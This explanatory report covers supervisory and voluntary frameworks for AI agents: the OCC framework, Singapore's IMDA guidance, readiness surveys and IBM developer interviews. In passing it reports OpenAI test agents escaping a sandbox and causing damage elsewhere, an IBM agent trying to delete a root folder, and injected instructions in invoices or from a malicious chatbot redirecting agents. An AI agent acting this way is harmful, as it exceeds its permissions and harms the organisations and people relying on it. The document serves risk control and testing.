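The title is confusing because AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person. The OCC (2026) uses "super intelligence" for everything the government used to call artificial intelligence, together with the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology, so the term includes even a chatbot that drafts letters. The OCC took the term from Executive Order 14434, which appeared in the Federal Register on 2 October. The OCC also disclosed that it had used such technology to help prepare the framework, and that a person had reviewed, edited and approved the text.

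The framework groups 16 components under six pillars.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the system may carry out | Defined purpose and permitted use |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is unsuitable | Risk classification |
| Control | How the bank prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | Human controls, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity |
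| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Governance, human controls, performance monitoring, reporting |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and repairs failures | Operational resilience, cybersecurity |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testing, documentation, vendor risk, internal audit |

Human controls and cybersecurity each appear under two pillars. Model risk management, the whole subject of the 2011 guidance, is now one of 16 components.

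### Ranking systems by their consequences

The OCC suggests that banks rank each use of AI by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", which roughly means how much of the deciding and acting the bank has handed to the system. Technical sophistication matters less than these factors. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

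Suppose the simple agent pays any invoice under $10,000 that carries a valid order number. One evening a faulty data import gives it 300 copies of a $9,000 invoice, and by morning it has paid out $2.7 million. The drafting model might invent a clause in a contract, but an employee reads the draft before anyone signs it.

The April guidance would not count this payment agent as a model even if the regulators had not excluded agents. Its definition of a model leaves out software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A bank that listed only its models would therefore have missed the more dangerous system, and could have made that mistake long before generative AI existed.

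The framework illustrates the ranking with four tiers. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4, the lowest, as covering systems under human control that expose no customer or financial data. Tier 1 covers systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances. Real-time credit decisions are in Tier 1, while AI-assisted underwriting and messages that an agent sends to customers are in Tier 2, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The OCC prescribes no scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

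Generative AI can also rank as high risk. Legal 500 notes that the OCC warns about systems that quote customers invented fees or interest rates. A customer-service chatbot can do this without any access to the customer's account, and its answers reach customers without the employee review that makes the internal drafting model relatively safe.

### What examiners may ask

An examiner reviewing the agent that edits account records might start by asking what the bank has allowed it to do. The OCC suggests stating this in testable terms, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026). For example, "changes a postal address after an identity check, and never a credit limit" can be tested, while "helps customers with their accounts" is too vague.

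The OCC adds that a bank may treat any action outside the approved purpose as a control failure, even if the result looks reasonable. If the agent raised a customer's credit limit and the customer deserved the increase, a reviewer who looked only at the result would approve it, but the bank could still treat it as a control failure if changing limits was outside the agent's approved purpose.

Examiners may also ask about the people who supervise the agent. The framework covers a human "in the loop" and one "on the loop", who watches the agent and can intervene, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Where the consequences are more serious, examiners may consider whether these people have enough information, authority and practical ability to step in, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And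 Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). For example, an employee who sees only the new address can't tell whether a thief requested it.

Steptoe reports that the OCC recognises that validating a system at one point in time may not be enough if its outputs vary or its behaviour changes. Morrison Foerster adds that banks may adjust how often, how widely and how independently they validate a system, depending partly on how fast it changes. The FDA's practice of approving a range of changes in advance would be one way to do this, but neither firm's summary includes such a scheme for banks.

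National Law Review warns that a bank's existing software vendor may add an agent or replace the underlying model without any change to the contract.

Banks also need to plan for recovery. National Law Review points out that an agent can alter account records or send unauthorised payments without a break-in or an outage, so the bank's usual security monitoring may not detect it. The bank therefore needs records that let staff reconstruct what the agent did, and a way to suspend it and reverse its changes. For errors that harm customers, Legal 500 reports that the OCC suggests finding everyone affected, assessing the harm to each person and having someone independent verify that the repair is complete. A bank that finds one customer whose new card went to a thief would therefore correct that record and check for other affected customers.

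None of this is compulsory. The OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and it does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework. The law firm Jones Day still thinks examiners may refer to it in upcoming inspections. Law firms have a commercial interest in telling banks to prepare, but banks have little reason to ignore a published list of questions that examiners may ask.

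### Are agents a separate kind of risk?

The April exclusion suggests that agents need separate treatment. The November framework can support the same reading, since the OCC would have had less reason to write it if existing guidance covered these systems well. The OCC acknowledges that controls developed for traditional technologies may be inadequate for generative and agentic AI, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*.

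Yet the OCC tells examiners not to treat super intelligence as a separate risk category. Banks also don't have to set a separate risk appetite for it, or how much of this risk they will accept. An agent that approves a bad loan causes a credit loss, and one that pays the wrong account causes an operational loss, just as an employee making the same mistake would.

These positions are compatible because a familiar kind of loss can require a new kind of check. The bank can record a fraudulent address change as an operational loss, but it still needs to test whether text written by a stranger can cause the agent to make one.

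But a bank that relies entirely on its old categories could miss a common cause. Suppose its lending, payments and customer-service departments each run an agent on the same vendor's model, and an update makes all three less reliable. Each department sees a modest rise in errors and records it under its own category. The 2011 guidance asked banks to look at models in aggregate partly because several can rely on the same data or methods and fail together. The OCC's framework does not require a bank to add up its AI risk across departments, but Morrison Foerster lists concentrations among the matters that internal reports may cover, and a bank with several agents on one model has good reason to include them.

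### The request for information

In April the OCC wrote that the three regulators planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about model risk management and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 13 November, almost seven months later, lists no such request. But it covers only the OCC's own bulletins and skips number 2026-14, so the regulators may have published a request that it doesn't include.

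The OCC has asked for comments on related proposed guidance about managing the risks of outside vendors. It published the proposal on 11 September and extended the comment period on 13 November.

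## One authority's guidance for generative AI and for agents (Singapore, 2024 and 2026)

While US bank regulators were still working out how to treat generative AI and agents, Singapore published separate guidance on each. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's digital industries, worked on the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) of the AI Verify Foundation, a body Singapore set up to develop tools for testing AI. IMDA published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and version 1.5, which draws on feedback from more than 60 companies, in May. In *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the law firm Bird & Bird counts the agentic framework among Singapore's non-binding guidance.

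### What IMDA kept and what it changed

| | Generative AI, 2024 | Agents, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Policymakers, industry, researchers and the public, with much of the advice for model developers | Organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them | New |
| Harms | Invented facts, bias, copyright infringement, misinformation, misuse | Wrong, unauthorised or biased actions, data breaches, disruption of connected systems | Bias kept, false output adapted to wrong action, unauthorised action and disruption new |
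| Limits on the system | Filters on inputs and outputs | Filters, plus least privilege, a separate identity for each agent and a way to take it offline | Filters kept, the rest new |
| Testing | Benchmarks, attacks by testers, outside auditors | The same kinds of test, extended to whole tasks, tool use and groups of agents | Adapted |
| After release | Reports of weaknesses and incidents, sometimes to governments and the public | Logs, live alerts, gradual release, review of changes | Adapted |
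| Content and training data | Data quality, copyright, watermarks | Not among the four parts | Dropped |
| Human responsibility | Developers, deployers and cloud companies share it according to their control | The deploying organisation stays accountable, assigns duties to its teams and sets approval points | Sharing kept, approval points new |

Some of these differences come from the change of audience. Copyright and watermarks matter much more to a model developer or a government than to a firm that wants to automate its accounts. Singapore also already had guidance for organisations that use AI, written in 2019 and 2020 for older systems that make predictions from past data, so the lack of permission rules in the 2024 text doesn't show that Singapore thought a chatbot needed none. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the ministry's launch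 statement, names the 2020 guidance as the foundation for the agentic framework and doesn't mention the 2024 one.

Testing is a fairer comparison, because both texts discuss it at length. In 2024 the AI Verify Foundation described two main methods: scoring a model on sets of questions and having testers try to break it. In 2026 IMDA still considered such tests relevant, but it also wanted organisations to check whether an agent uses the right tool with the right input and asks for approval when it should. The difference in audience can't explain that addition, since a system that only answers questions has no tools to misuse.

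IMDA calls the risks of agents "familiar", because agents inherit the weaknesses of ordinary software and of language models. Language models sometimes make things up, for example, so a chatbot may invent a book and an agent may try to use a tool that doesn't exist. Least privilege is not a new idea either, although the 2024 text doesn't include it.

### The four parts, applied to an agent that pays invoices

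Under the agentic framework, organisations should assess and limit the risks before deployment, make people accountable, add technical controls and tests, and equip users to act responsibly. In an invented example, a manufacturer receives 600 supplier invoices a month and wants an agent to pay them.

The company would start by assessing how much harm an error could do and how likely one is. Both are high for this agent, because payments are hard to reverse and any invoice could contain hostile instructions. IMDA warns that fixed software suits some tasks better than an agent, so the company should first consider using the agent only to read the invoices.

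It could go further by letting the agent pay only accounts on an approved supplier list, which the agent can't edit, and by capping payments at $50,000 a day. With this cap, the simple payment agent in the previous section would have lost $45,000 overnight instead of $2.7 million.

The approval points are harder to set. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, but it also describes having people approve only payments above a certain amount. At five minutes each, approving all 600 invoices would take 50 hours a month. If staff approved only invoices that are large, come from a new supplier or don't match an order, they might have 120 to check, which would take ten hours. IMDA advises keeping each request short and making the risk clear. An invoice request could show the invoice, the order, the delivery record and any recent change to the supplier's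 bank details. If no approver is available, the payment should wait.

To test the agent, the company could run complete invoices through a copy of its payment system, including genuine invoices, duplicates, bills for goods that never arrived, and invoices with a hidden instruction to pay someone else. One test should cut the connection to the bank just after a payment, because an agent that receives an error message may pay again. Staff should also attempt forbidden payments through the agent's account to check that the software blocks them. The company could then start with small invoices from ten suppliers, and repeat the tests whenever the vendor updates the model or someone adds a tool.

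Finance staff need to know which payments the agent can make, which data it reads, what they have to check and whom to call when it goes wrong. A supplier who writes about a late payment should learn immediately that an agent is answering and how to reach a person. IMDA also worries that employees will forget how to do the work themselves. Staff could process 20 invoices by hand each month so that the company can still pay its suppliers when the agent is offline.

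### Several agents, and reviewers who approve everything

The January version already warned that one agent's mistake can spread to others and that agents can interact unpredictably. Version 1.5 goes into more detail. Agents may interpret the same request differently or pursue conflicting goals, as when one offers refunds that another blocks. Pricing agents at rival companies might settle on higher prices without anyone telling them to collude. A company may also lose track of how many agents it has. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that IMDA added system complexity and the use of outside vendors' agents to the factors that make harm more likely.

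IMDA uses the example of a false stock figure that leads to a wrong order. Suppose the manufacturer has 500 motors, but its stock agent reports 50. A purchasing agent orders 450 more, and the supplier delivers them. The payment agent correctly pays the invoice, which matches both the order and the delivery. The manufacturer now owns 450 motors it doesn't need, even though every check on the payment worked.

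IMDA recommends testing agents together, limiting the memory they share, and making them exchange information in fixed formats instead of free text. A fixed format makes it harder to pass on hidden instructions, but the false figure would still get through because 50 is a valid number. The company would need to test all three agents on stock records with known errors, or have someone count the motors before a large order.

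Version 1.5 suggests two warning signs of automation bias. People seldom reject or change what the agent proposes (a low override rate), or they respond very quickly. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support to the second sign, because people took longer on the tasks where they fixed a hidden defect.

The override rate is harder to interpret, because it is also low when the agent makes few mistakes. Suppose 1 per cent of the 120 invoices that staff check each month are wrong. A reviewer who catches every error would have nothing to reject in about 30 per cent of months (0.99¹²⁰), and in those months would have the same override rate, zero, as someone who approves everything unread. The manufacturer could learn more by adding 20 faulty invoices to the queue, with payment disabled, and counting how many the reviewer catches.

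### How Dayos sorted its IT requests

Most of the company cases in version 1.5 describe a design rather than its results. One of the more detailed cases comes from Dayos, a business software company based in Singapore, which replaced its own IT help desk system with an agent. Before launch, Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

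| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Act once the user confirms, with no engineer involved |
| 30% | Changes to the list of accounts, failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a repair, which an engineer must approve |
| 10% | Changes to live systems, security settings or permissions | Nothing |

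A reviewer audits a selection of the automatic actions every two weeks. Dayos considers this enough because every action in that group is reversible.

Password resets show a weakness in that reasoning. If an impostor obtains one, an engineer can reset the password again but can't undo whatever the impostor has already read. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help, because the impostor would be the one confirming, and an audit might come two weeks later. Dayos may well check identities in a way the case study leaves out. Still, a company that copies its three questions should also ask whether it can reverse an action's consequences, not just the action.

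Dayos reports that the switch took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. Another company, Cyber Sierra, reports that its agents cut the work of answering a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. The companies' figures measure cost or speed. Neither case includes an error rate, so the cases don't show whether the controls prevented harm.

A trial by Google and three Singapore government agencies is more informative about failures. The agents operated a web browser, and one of their tasks was to help people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application didn't need, sometimes because it treated everything it had received as required. In another test, a malicious chatbot sometimes got the agent to open web addresses the attacker chose. The trial shows that realistic tests can find faults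 before the public is exposed to them, but not whether organisations that follow IMDA's advice have fewer incidents.

### Paperwork without control

Critics of voluntary guidance can argue that it mainly produces documents. A company could write a risk assessment, assign responsibilities, train its staff and still give the agent an account that can pay anyone. Written rules did not prevent the incidents at Deloitte and PocketOS.

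Companies featured in Version 1.5 don't necessarily follow all of its advice. Stability Solutions, which builds systems for recording and verifying data, runs 26 internal agents and has designed the system to have access to as much information as possible, whereas IMDA recommends least privilege. The company is more careful with its first public-facing agent, and employees check outsiders' messages before the agent sees them. But the internal agents choose which information the public one receives, so part of the protection depends on their judgement.

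IMDA's best answer to this objection is that it prefers limits enforced by software to instructions in a prompt. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, describes such limits for the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital authorisation that lists the records the agent may use and sets the maximum total it may pay. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and bank details stay inside that hardware, so a hostile message can't make the agent reveal them. Terminal 3 works in this field commercially and reports no outside test of the design, but an auditor could test it by asking the agent to pay more than the maximum.

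Few of the framework's other recommendations can be tested so directly. An auditor can confirm that employees attended a training course, but not that they will notice a bad invoice. So the objection is strongest where the guidance relies on people's attention. A company can partly answer it by measuring that attention, for example by planting errors and checking whether employees catch them.

Making the guidance compulsory would give an outsider the power to ask for evidence, as US bank examiners can even though their framework is not compulsory, but companies could still comply only on paper. Singapore may move in this direction for finance. Bird & Bird describes proposed guidelines on what regulators expect of financial institutions that use AI, including agents. Voluntary guidance is easier to revise, though. IMDA updated its framework after four months, whereas the EU's binding rules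 for high-risk systems that keep learning do not apply yet.

### Assessing an agent that nobody can predict

Another objection is that an assessment made in advance can't cover a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. IMDA concedes much of this, accepting that organisations can't anticipate every risk, that groups of agents may behave in ways that tests of individual agents don't reveal, and that some risk will always remain.

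An organisation can still assess what an agent is able to do, even if it can't predict the agent's behaviour. If the invoice agent can pay at most $50,000 a day and staff compare its payments with the bank statement every two days, it can pay out at most $100,000 between checks, however strangely it behaves. The money can only go to approved suppliers, who will often return it.

This depends on the agent being unable to bypass the limit, and OpenAI's test agents escaped their sandbox. The manufacturer would be safer if its bank enforced the limit, because the agent would then have to defeat a second organisation's security. A limit also doesn't prevent missed payments, and a supplier who goes unpaid for two months may stop delivering.

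Organisations can also learn about an agent gradually. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced two coding agents in October 2025. At first it let only its own employees use them, on less critical systems and without connections to outside tools. In the next phase it is extending them to other agencies and then to contractors. Users found the constant approval requests tiring, so GovTech now lets the agents run some commands without approval inside a closed environment. It would probably have missed this problem if it had assessed the agents only once, before launch.

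Gradual release works less well for an agent that keeps changing. Version 1.5 recommends a new review after events such as a model update, a change to a tool or a drop in performance. Saved notes can change an agent's behaviour before any of these events occurs, so the manufacturer would have to add memory changes to its own list of events that trigger a review.

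## How ready companies are (surveys and interviews)

The companies in IMDA's case studies chose to take part, so the case studies are weak evidence of how ready other companies are for agents. Surveys cover many more companies and mostly find that few are ready. But the organisations that publish these surveys usually sell advice, research or software for the problem they report.

### Blackman's argument

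Reid Blackman argued in *Organizations Aren't Ready for the Risks of Agentic AI* (Harvard Business Review, June 2025) that companies' risk programmes had fallen behind the technology. Blackman, a former philosophy professor, runs an AI ethics consultancy.

He describes five stages of growing complexity, from basic predictive tools to networks of agents that interact within and across companies. He argues that most companies designed their programmes for narrow AI, which does one job, such as scoring loan applications. Connected agents work too fast and handle too much data for a person to check their actions in real time. Safety then depends on testing before release and monitoring afterwards, and most companies lack the systems for both.

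His evidence comes from his own consulting work. IDM's *Companies Unprepared for Surge in Autonomous AI Systems* quotes him as having "yet to encounter" an organisation with the staff or resources for even the second stage. His clients may not be typical, since a company that hires an adviser on AI risk may be unusually worried or careful.

The article is mainly about programmes for narrow AI, so it doesn't settle whether good governance of generative AI prepares a company for agents. Blackman gave a more relevant example in a later People Managing People podcast, *Why Traditional AI Risk Frameworks Are Breaking Down*. A large consumer goods company had rewritten its policy for generative AI, and he thought the result was probably the most robust his firm had helped a client pass. His team was still adapting it to each department when agents arrived and made it out of date. He has never seen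 a large company pass such a policy in under nine months. If METR's time horizons double every four months, they grow nearly fivefold in nine months.

Blackman also guessed how much of an older policy applies to a particular agent. Of 20 procedures, perhaps ten apply and ten are irrelevant, and another ten that the agent needs are missing. He uses these numbers to argue that the approach is broken. But they also imply that a company with the old policy already has half the procedures the agent needs, which puts it ahead of a company that has none.

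### What the surveys counted

For *State of AI trust in 2026*, McKinsey surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. It scored each organisation on four levels, from basic practices to a comprehensive programme. The average score was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier. About 30 per cent reached level three or higher on controls for agents, which McKinsey assessed for the first time.

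About the same share of companies reached level three on AI strategy and on governance in general, so on McKinsey's scale they are about as far behind in governing AI as a whole as in controlling agents. McKinsey did not publish the questionnaire with these results, so outsiders can't check what level three requires.

The IT services company R Systems commissioned the research firm Everest Group to survey mid-sized companies. TechTarget's *Agentic governance must go beyond traditional IT practice* gives the sample as 206 organisations. R Systems' *Over 40% of Mid-Market Enterprises Leapfrog AI Adoption to Accelerate Competitiveness* reports that 7 per cent, or about 14 companies, had policies specific to agents. Another 30 per cent, approximately, had a generic AI framework or no policy.

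The published summaries don't define an agent-specific policy or describe what the remaining companies, about 63 per cent, had. Some of them may have extended an existing policy to cover agents, which could work well. The full report, Everest Group's *Agentic AI 2026*, costs $1,099.

The survey found that 15 per cent of companies already used agents across several functions. Even if every company with an agent-specific policy were in that group, more than half of the group would still lack one.

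Two other surveys give figures in between. Gartner, a research firm, surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025, and 13 per cent thought they had the right governance structures for agents, according to IDM's *Governance Gaps Stall AI Agent Adoption*. Deloitte found in its 2026 survey that about 80 per cent of organisations lacked mature governance for agents.

| Survey | What counts as ready | Share that is ready |
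|---|---|---|
| R Systems and Everest Group | A policy specific to agents | 7% |
| Gartner | Appropriate governance structures, in the manager's own opinion | 13% |
| Deloitte | Mature governance, such as limits on agents' decisions, live monitoring and audit trails | About 20% |
| McKinsey | Level three or four on controls for agents | About 30% |

The highest figure is more than four times the lowest, probably in large part because each survey used a different standard. All four publishers have a commercial reason to find a gap, as does R Systems, which launched a product for integrating agents into large companies.

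Companies may also misjudge their own readiness. *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, a survey by the software vendor Sinequa, found that only 46 per cent of organisations that reported having agents were running what Sinequa counted as true agents. It concluded that self-reported maturity is an unreliable signal. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey commissioned by the vendor Token Security, most companies reported good visibility into their agents, yet unapproved AI was widespread and security incidents were frequent.

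The surveys show even less about what happens to unprepared companies. About 8 per cent of the 500 organisations McKinsey surveyed, or roughly 40, reported an AI incident, much the same share as a year earlier. McKinsey concludes that confidence in companies' responses has declined, citing the almost 60 per cent of affected organisations that rated the response as satisfactory or worse. But that is only about two dozen organisations, and some of them rated the response "satisfactory".

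### Thirty-five developers at IBM

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) examines how people who build AI agents deal with the risks day to day. The researchers interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams for about an hour each. Each developer ranked five risks, chosen at random from those they had called relevant to their product. Each developer also took one risk their team had tried to reduce and mapped its causes and consequences, along with the controls against each.

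The developers' concerns covered ten risks. Lee and colleagues compared these with the AI Risk Atlas, which combines risks from several frameworks, and found that the catalogue did not fully cover three.

| Risk | Developers who raised it | Fully in the atlas? |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate results | 19 | Yes |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 | Yes |
| Leaks of personal or company data | 14 | Yes |
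| Attacks on connected systems, or damage to them | 10 | Yes |
| The agent breaks rules set for it | 8 | No |
| Results that nobody can reproduce | 8 | Yes |
| Unclear responsibility for an action | 8 | Yes |
| Errors that build up | 7 | No |
| Delays that build up | 4 | No |
| Attackers gain access to the agent | 3 | Yes |

The atlas already includes risks specific to agents, so a "yes" doesn't mean a chatbot has the same risk. The numbers reflect what developers were thinking about, not how often problems occur. But some developers had seen problems themselves. For example, IBM's cybersecurity team had flagged one developer's IT agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a computer.

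Developers prioritized risks that threatened the product's success. They considered how well the agent would do its task (14 developers), whether people would want to use it (13), how serious a failure in live use would be (12) and whether the agent might break regulations (11). One developer put off dealing with the risk of the agent exploiting users' trust because it belonged much later in the product plan. Another ranked leaks of confidential data highly, partly because nobody fully understood how to prevent them.

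A team that ranks risks this way may overlook harm to people who will never be its customers. OpenAI's test agents, for example, did their damage at another company.

Developers often had reasons not to deal with risks they recognised. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering cost, and 15 saw some risks as another team's responsibility. One developer's agent relied on a tool with a security weakness, but the team that owned the tool did not consider fixing it a priority.

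Many of the controls also made the agents less useful. Fifteen developers restricted an agent's freedom to adapt, and one of them replaced it with a fixed sequence of steps. Seventeen worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because a language model did the checking.

IBM already had an AI Ethics Board and company-wide governance software at the time. Yet nine of the 35 developers described agents as too new for organisations to have established practices or expertise, and one had found "zero resources available". Lee and colleagues did not assess how well IBM's arrangements covered agents, so useful guidance may have existed without reaching these developers. All 35 had already worked on agents' risks, so developers without that experience may know even less.

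### Does good generative AI governance predict good results with agents?

A study of one company can't show whether a company with weaker governance would have done worse. No published study appears to have compared how organisations with strong and weak generative AI governance later fared with agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, says that research on how to govern agents is still elementary.

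*The CASE Framework* (2026) comes closest to describing such a test. It cites a simulation in which organisations with more mature governance of agents had fewer incidents and fewer uncontrolled agents. The simulation's results depend on its designers' assumptions, and it did not measure governance of generative AI. *The CASE Framework* also criticises maturity models for counting governance activities without assessing whether those activities suit the system.

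*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) examines 480 real AI incidents. Compliance with the EU AI Act was 17 times higher when the organisation had detected the incident itself. Selection bias could explain this, according to the study. A company that monitors its systems closely probably also keeps better records, and the sample leaves out companies that had no incidents.

An experiment with agents suggests that general procedures help less than specific ones. In *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026), a uniform procedure raised agents' success from 24 to 40 per cent on tasks involving prior authorisation (an insurer's approval of medical treatment). Defining finished work separately for each task raised it to 68 per cent. This fits Blackman's complaint about standard lists of procedures, but an agent that completes more tasks may not be safer.

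Public incident records can't replace a comparison of companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry of 487 records. Agents built on generative models acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24 per cent) involved actual harm. That share doesn't measure the risk of using an agent, because it depends on which events researchers and companies disclosed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) adds that organisations define and report incidents differently, which makes comparison hard.

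A proper study would need at least four kinds of data.

1. **Earlier governance.** Researchers would have to measure each company's generative AI governance before it introduced agents. They could plant errors in AI-written documents and count how many the reviewers catch, instead of asking managers for a rating.
2. **Use of agents.** They would need the number of agents, what each account can change and how many actions it takes. Otherwise a company might look worse only because it uses more agents.
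3. **Results.** Every company would have to record incidents, near misses, losses and detection times under the same definitions.
4. **Other explanations.** Size, industry, budget and the quality of IT security could all affect the results.

Better monitoring could also make well-governed companies look worse, because they would detect a larger share of their incidents. Suppose 100 well-governed companies have 10 incidents and detect 8, while 100 poorly governed ones have 20 and detect 6. Researchers could avoid this problem by staging the same faults at every company, such as a hostile email or a duplicate invoice, and recording what each agent does and how soon staff notice.

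The study would also have to be large. If 8 per cent of poorly governed companies and 4 per cent of well-governed ones had an incident in a year, researchers would need about 550 companies in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The combined total of about 1,100 is more than twice McKinsey's sample. A study using staged faults would need fewer companies, because every company would face them.

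### The case for a head start

Some evidence suggests that experienced organisations have an advantage. An organisation with an inventory of its AI tools knows where to look for agents that vendors have added, though it still has to record what each agent can access. If each tool has a named owner, that person can already decide whether to suspend it. Staff who check vendors can add questions about saved memory and model updates to their existing checks.

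McKinsey found an average maturity score of 2.6 in organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI, compared with 1.8 in those without a clearly accountable function. The difference is large on a four-level scale, but it may be partly circular, because the score includes governance and could partly measure ownership itself. The IBM interviews separately suggest that ownership matters, since many developers saw risks as somebody else's responsibility.

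Training probably carries over too. Nearly 60 per cent of McKinsey's respondents called gaps in knowledge and training the main barrier to responsible AI, up from about 50 per cent a year earlier. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of about five years of research, also lists limited training among the main obstacles. Blackman observed that his most successful clients had invested heavily in training before they deployed the technology. An employee who has learned to distrust a chatbot's sources has reason to distrust an agent's report of what it did, but still has to learn how to check the agent's actions.

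But much of the useful experience may come from outside AI governance. Nine of the IBM developers adapted access control to their agents, and 14 used ordinary software practices such as backups, monitoring and code review. An article published by INFORMS (2026), a professional society for operations research, applies an existing cyber-resilience framework directly to agents. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* praises the bank BNY for a workforce ready to manage highly autonomous agents in a tightly regulated business. Forrester, which sells research, still considers the threats from agents new in kind and thinks quarterly reviews can't control them.

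So a company with strong IT security and little experience of chatbots might be better prepared than one with weak security and more chatbot experience. Many companies won't have much AI experience anyway. In the R Systems survey, more than 40 per cent were skipping the usual earlier stages of AI adoption and moving directly to agents.

A company can test with little effort how well its earlier governance experience has prepared it for agents. It can pick one agent from its inventory, ask the named owner to list everything the agent's account can change, and time how long the owner takes to shut the agent off.
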